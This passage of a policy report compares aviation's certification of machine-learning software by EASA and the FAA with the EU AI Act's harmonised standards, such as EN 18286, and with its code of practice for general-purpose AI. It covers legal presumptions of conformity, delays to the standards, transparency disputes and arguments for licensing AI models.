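EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. In its November 2025 slides, EASA compares the Act's text on bias with the objectives in the concept paper. It kept some ethics objectives unchanged and moved the risk of relying too much on AI into the material on human factors.

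### The missing industry standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, is writing an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If EASA and the FAA both recognised it, a developer could submit much the same evidence to both.

The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026 while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

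The first edition of the standard will cover only offline supervised learning, up to Level C. It will leave out information security and human factors, so EASA will need other methods for those objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA was worried it would arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a poor model. But evidence about the finished model is subject to the limits of testing described above, so regulators will probably need evidence about both the process and the model.

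### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than detailed objectives. Under these principles, developers should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and should begin with less critical functions. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The first approvals will cover only learned AI.

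Collins Aerospace has already tested this approach with a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaced a computationally intensive algorithm with a small neural network. Collins chose the function partly because the risk was low, since it is at Level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a particular project.

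Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, treat this as proof that a neural network can pass through existing procedures. It is good evidence for a simple advisory function, but much weaker evidence for a landing system, where the inputs are images and there may be no conventional algorithm to compare the network with.

### Do the objectives leave applicants guessing?

Developers have some reason to complain that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for achieving them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the way to achieve these objectives as an open question for that reason.

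EASA could answer that goal-based rules leave methods open on purpose. Endorsing a method too early could also spread a mistake across the industry, as happened with the FAA's guidance on pilots' responses. And a developer can agree on a method with the regulator before doing most of the work, so it does not have to guess.

But an agreement with one developer does little to help the next one. A large manufacturer can sustain months of discussion with EASA, while a start-up may not know what evidence to budget for. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that regulators publish more detailed review items and issue papers for common uses of AI, which would help without giving any method a presumption of compliance too early.

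The complaint is also stronger for some objectives than for others. A developer can work out how to document its training environment, but will find it much harder to know how tight a generalisation bound has to be or how many empty cells a dataset may contain. EASA could leave the method open and still say what result it would accept, at least for the less critical systems it is now prepared to approve.

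## Harmonised standards and codes of practice under the EU AI Act compared

Like aviation regulation, the EU AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to voluntary documents. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, these documents are harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the main document is a code of practice. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, much as an airline does when it follows an AMC, but following the code gives less protection.

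### How a standard gains legal effect

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. Its laws set "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical details, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which in May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for standards on high-risk AI. A Commission FAQ lists ten areas for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, and around 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to the trade union confederation ETUC (2025).

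Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not vote or draft. They can warn the committee early if a draft is likely to fail the Commission's review. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks that it covers the Act's requirements and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only from then on. The Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

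Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a system conforming to a cited standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which would have to disprove conformity. An AMC gives firmer protection, because an aviation authority has to accept it as a way of meeting the rule.

### The first standard: EN 18286

EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation. The citation came three months after adoption and nearly three and a half years after the first request.

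CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company could follow the standard fully and still have to prove that its data are good enough and its system is accurate.

It is not entirely clear how Article 40 applies to this standard. The European Commission's standardisation request described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 is in a later section of the Act. However, recital 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, refers to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations". That suggests lawmakers expected the presumption to cover Article 17 too.

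Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants already follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and would rather not adopt another system. It may keep its own approach, but it would have to show how it fills the gaps, because the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act. It would not need permission first, since providers of hiring software assess their own systems before selling them. An authority might examine the company's approach only after a complaint. An airline, by contrast, must get approval before it uses an alternative means of compliance (AltMoC).

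The Act is stricter about biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Under Article 43, a provider that applies the relevant standards in full can assess its own system. If it applies them only in part, or if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, an independent assessor called a notified body must check the system before it goes on sale.

### Common specifications as the fallback

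Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications itself if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable time.

Common specifications are the AI Act's closest equivalent to AMC, because a public authority adopts them and they carry a presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. EASA applies a similar test to alternatives to its AMC on flight software.

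The European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would replace deficient AI standards with common specifications. Missed deadlines alone do not determine whether it will, because the Commission can still expect the standards to arrive within a reasonable time.

### How late standards delayed the law

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. At that time, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

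Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for systems in listed areas such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures as well as delays in the standards.

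The Commission had proposed starting the rules early if standards and other support were ready in time, and otherwise on fixed dates. Lawmakers kept those dates and dropped the early start. Companies now know when the rules will start, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

In principle, the EU could have applied the rules on time and let companies justify their own methods, as an airline can when EASA has published no AMC. But authorities have to judge those methods, and many of the authorities for the AI Act were not ready, whereas aviation had experienced national authorities.

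The 2026 regulation also put machinery under the same arrangement as aviation. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

Until the Commission cites standards or adopts common specifications on AI for machinery, manufacturers can use the ones for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with machinery law. For example, a company making a robot arm with an AI safety function could rely on the AI Act standard for robustness. But that standard is also unfinished, so this option is of little use for now.

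### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. Providers have a code of practice instead. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting under Article 56, and thirteen independent experts led it, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed it as adequate.

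The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

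Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The wording resembles aviation's, but recital 41 of the 2026 regulation confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives, apparently by mistake for 55(2).)

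One of the code's safety commitments, Commitment 8, illustrates the difference. A provider must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment and provides a checklist, much as EASA's guidance material explains an AMC. A provider that completes the checklist has good evidence to show the Commission, but the Commission may still find that the provider has not complied with the Act.

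The code also influences companies that have not signed it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that these companies compare their own measures with the code in a "gap analysis", and warned that they might receive more requests for information. A company that does not sign may therefore still have to explain its measures by comparing them with the code. Legal scholars have raised the same concern about AMC.

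Meta is the obvious candidate for the alternative route, along with xAI for the two chapters it did not sign. The Commission does not appear to have published an assessment of either company's methods, which is not surprising because it began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Without an assessment, other companies have to guess what "adequate" means.

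### The four instruments compared

| | AMC | FAA advisory circular | Harmonised standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | EASA | FAA | European standards bodies | Independent experts, with the AI Office as organiser |
| **Endorser** | EASA's executive director | FAA | Commission, by citation in the Official Journal | Commission and AI Board, by assessing adequacy |
| **Legal effect** | Presumption of compliance | Reasonable expectation of approval, but no presumption | Presumption of conformity once cited | Providers may rely on it, but no presumption |
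| **Who judges alternatives, and when** | Competent authority, before use | FAA, during certification | Usually a national authority, after sale; for some systems, a notified body before sale | Commission, with no approval required before release |
| **Speed** | No fixed cycle; normally three months for public comment | No fixed cycle; one major circular stood unchanged for 36 years | Nearly three and a half years from first AI request to first citation | About nine months to draft the first code |
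| **Free access** | Yes, but some industry standards it relies on cost money | Yes, with the same exception | Usually sold; the public can request access | Yes |

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, and EN 18286 is sold as a PDF. Two non-profit organisations challenged this practice in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), after the Commission refused them free access to several harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The European Commission (2024) has since acknowledged that people may be able to obtain such standards by requesting access to documents. Making a request is less convenient than reading an AMC on EASA's website, although the AMC on flight software relies on an industry standard that EUROCAE sells.

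The judgment concerned finished standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter in May 2026 that the Court did not decide whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained about this secrecy in July 2025. It argued that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, and that its department responsible for AI held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

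The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a related objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, to do much of the real rule-making. Engineers on a committee can agree on how to measure error rates, but it is much less clear that they should decide how much unfairness in hiring is acceptable.

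The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Consumer and trade union groups take part in JTC 21, and the consumer body ANEC reports contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But taking part does not guarantee these groups much influence over the text.

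Aviation also relies on industry committees, for flight software for example. Manufacturers know things about their products that regulators do not, so excluding them would probably produce worse methods. Aviation regulation and the AI Act differ more in what the public can see and what the regulator can change. EASA publishes draft AMC with its responses to comments, and can rewrite the text. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the legal requirements, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that does.

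In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). These aims may conflict, because consensus takes longer with more participants.

### Arguments about applying aviation's approach to AI

Some researchers want AI developers to need approval before release, as aircraft manufacturers do. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments consider licences for the most capable models, and noted that licensing is common in industries such as air travel. One difficulty is that AI companies release new models every few months, while an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. A regulator could reduce the burden by reviewing only significant changes in detail, as aviation authorities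 do with changes to a certified design. It would still need experts who understood the models. The US regulator approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

Approval also requires some agreement on what to test. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, argues that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour can be random, depends on data and changes over its lifetime, and because evaluation methods are immature. Galisai proposes general standards that specify the process and the evidence, with sector profiles that set the thresholds. For example, a general standard could require a company to measure error rates across groups of people, and a profile for hiring could state what difference between groups is too large.

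This is a sensible division, and EASA plans a similar one, adapting its general AI proposal to each part of aviation. But the division leaves the hardest decisions to the people writing the profiles. Until they make those decisions, companies will know what evidence to collect but not whether it is good enough.

Aviation's history of investigating accidents is another part of its appeal. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) presents the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and cites aviation as a model. A shared database helps developers avoid repeating one another's mistakes, and it could also reveal flaws in an accepted method.

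AI incidents can be much harder to detect than plane crashes. If a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, they may never learn that software was involved, so a database built from reports would miss many such cases. The AI Act's logging requirements could help, because auditors could search the logs for patterns of unfair rejection without waiting for complaints.

General-purpose models raise a more basic problem because nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot to do, whereas the developer of a runway-detection system can define its operating conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, offers a partial answer by proposing an operational design domain for more general AI systems as well. A bank could define its chatbot's domain as questions about mortgages, test it on those questions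 and block others. The approach is much less useful to a company that sells access to the same model for almost any purpose.

The code of practice starts from possible harms instead of operating conditions. Providers assess, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. This makes the task manageable, but the evidence is weaker than it could be with defined operating conditions, because testers may miss a dangerous ability that a determined user later discovers. Other practices from safety-critical industries do not need defined operating conditions. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 traces the commitment's measures on responsibilities, resources and risk culture to such industries, and a provider can apply those measures whatever its customers do with the model.
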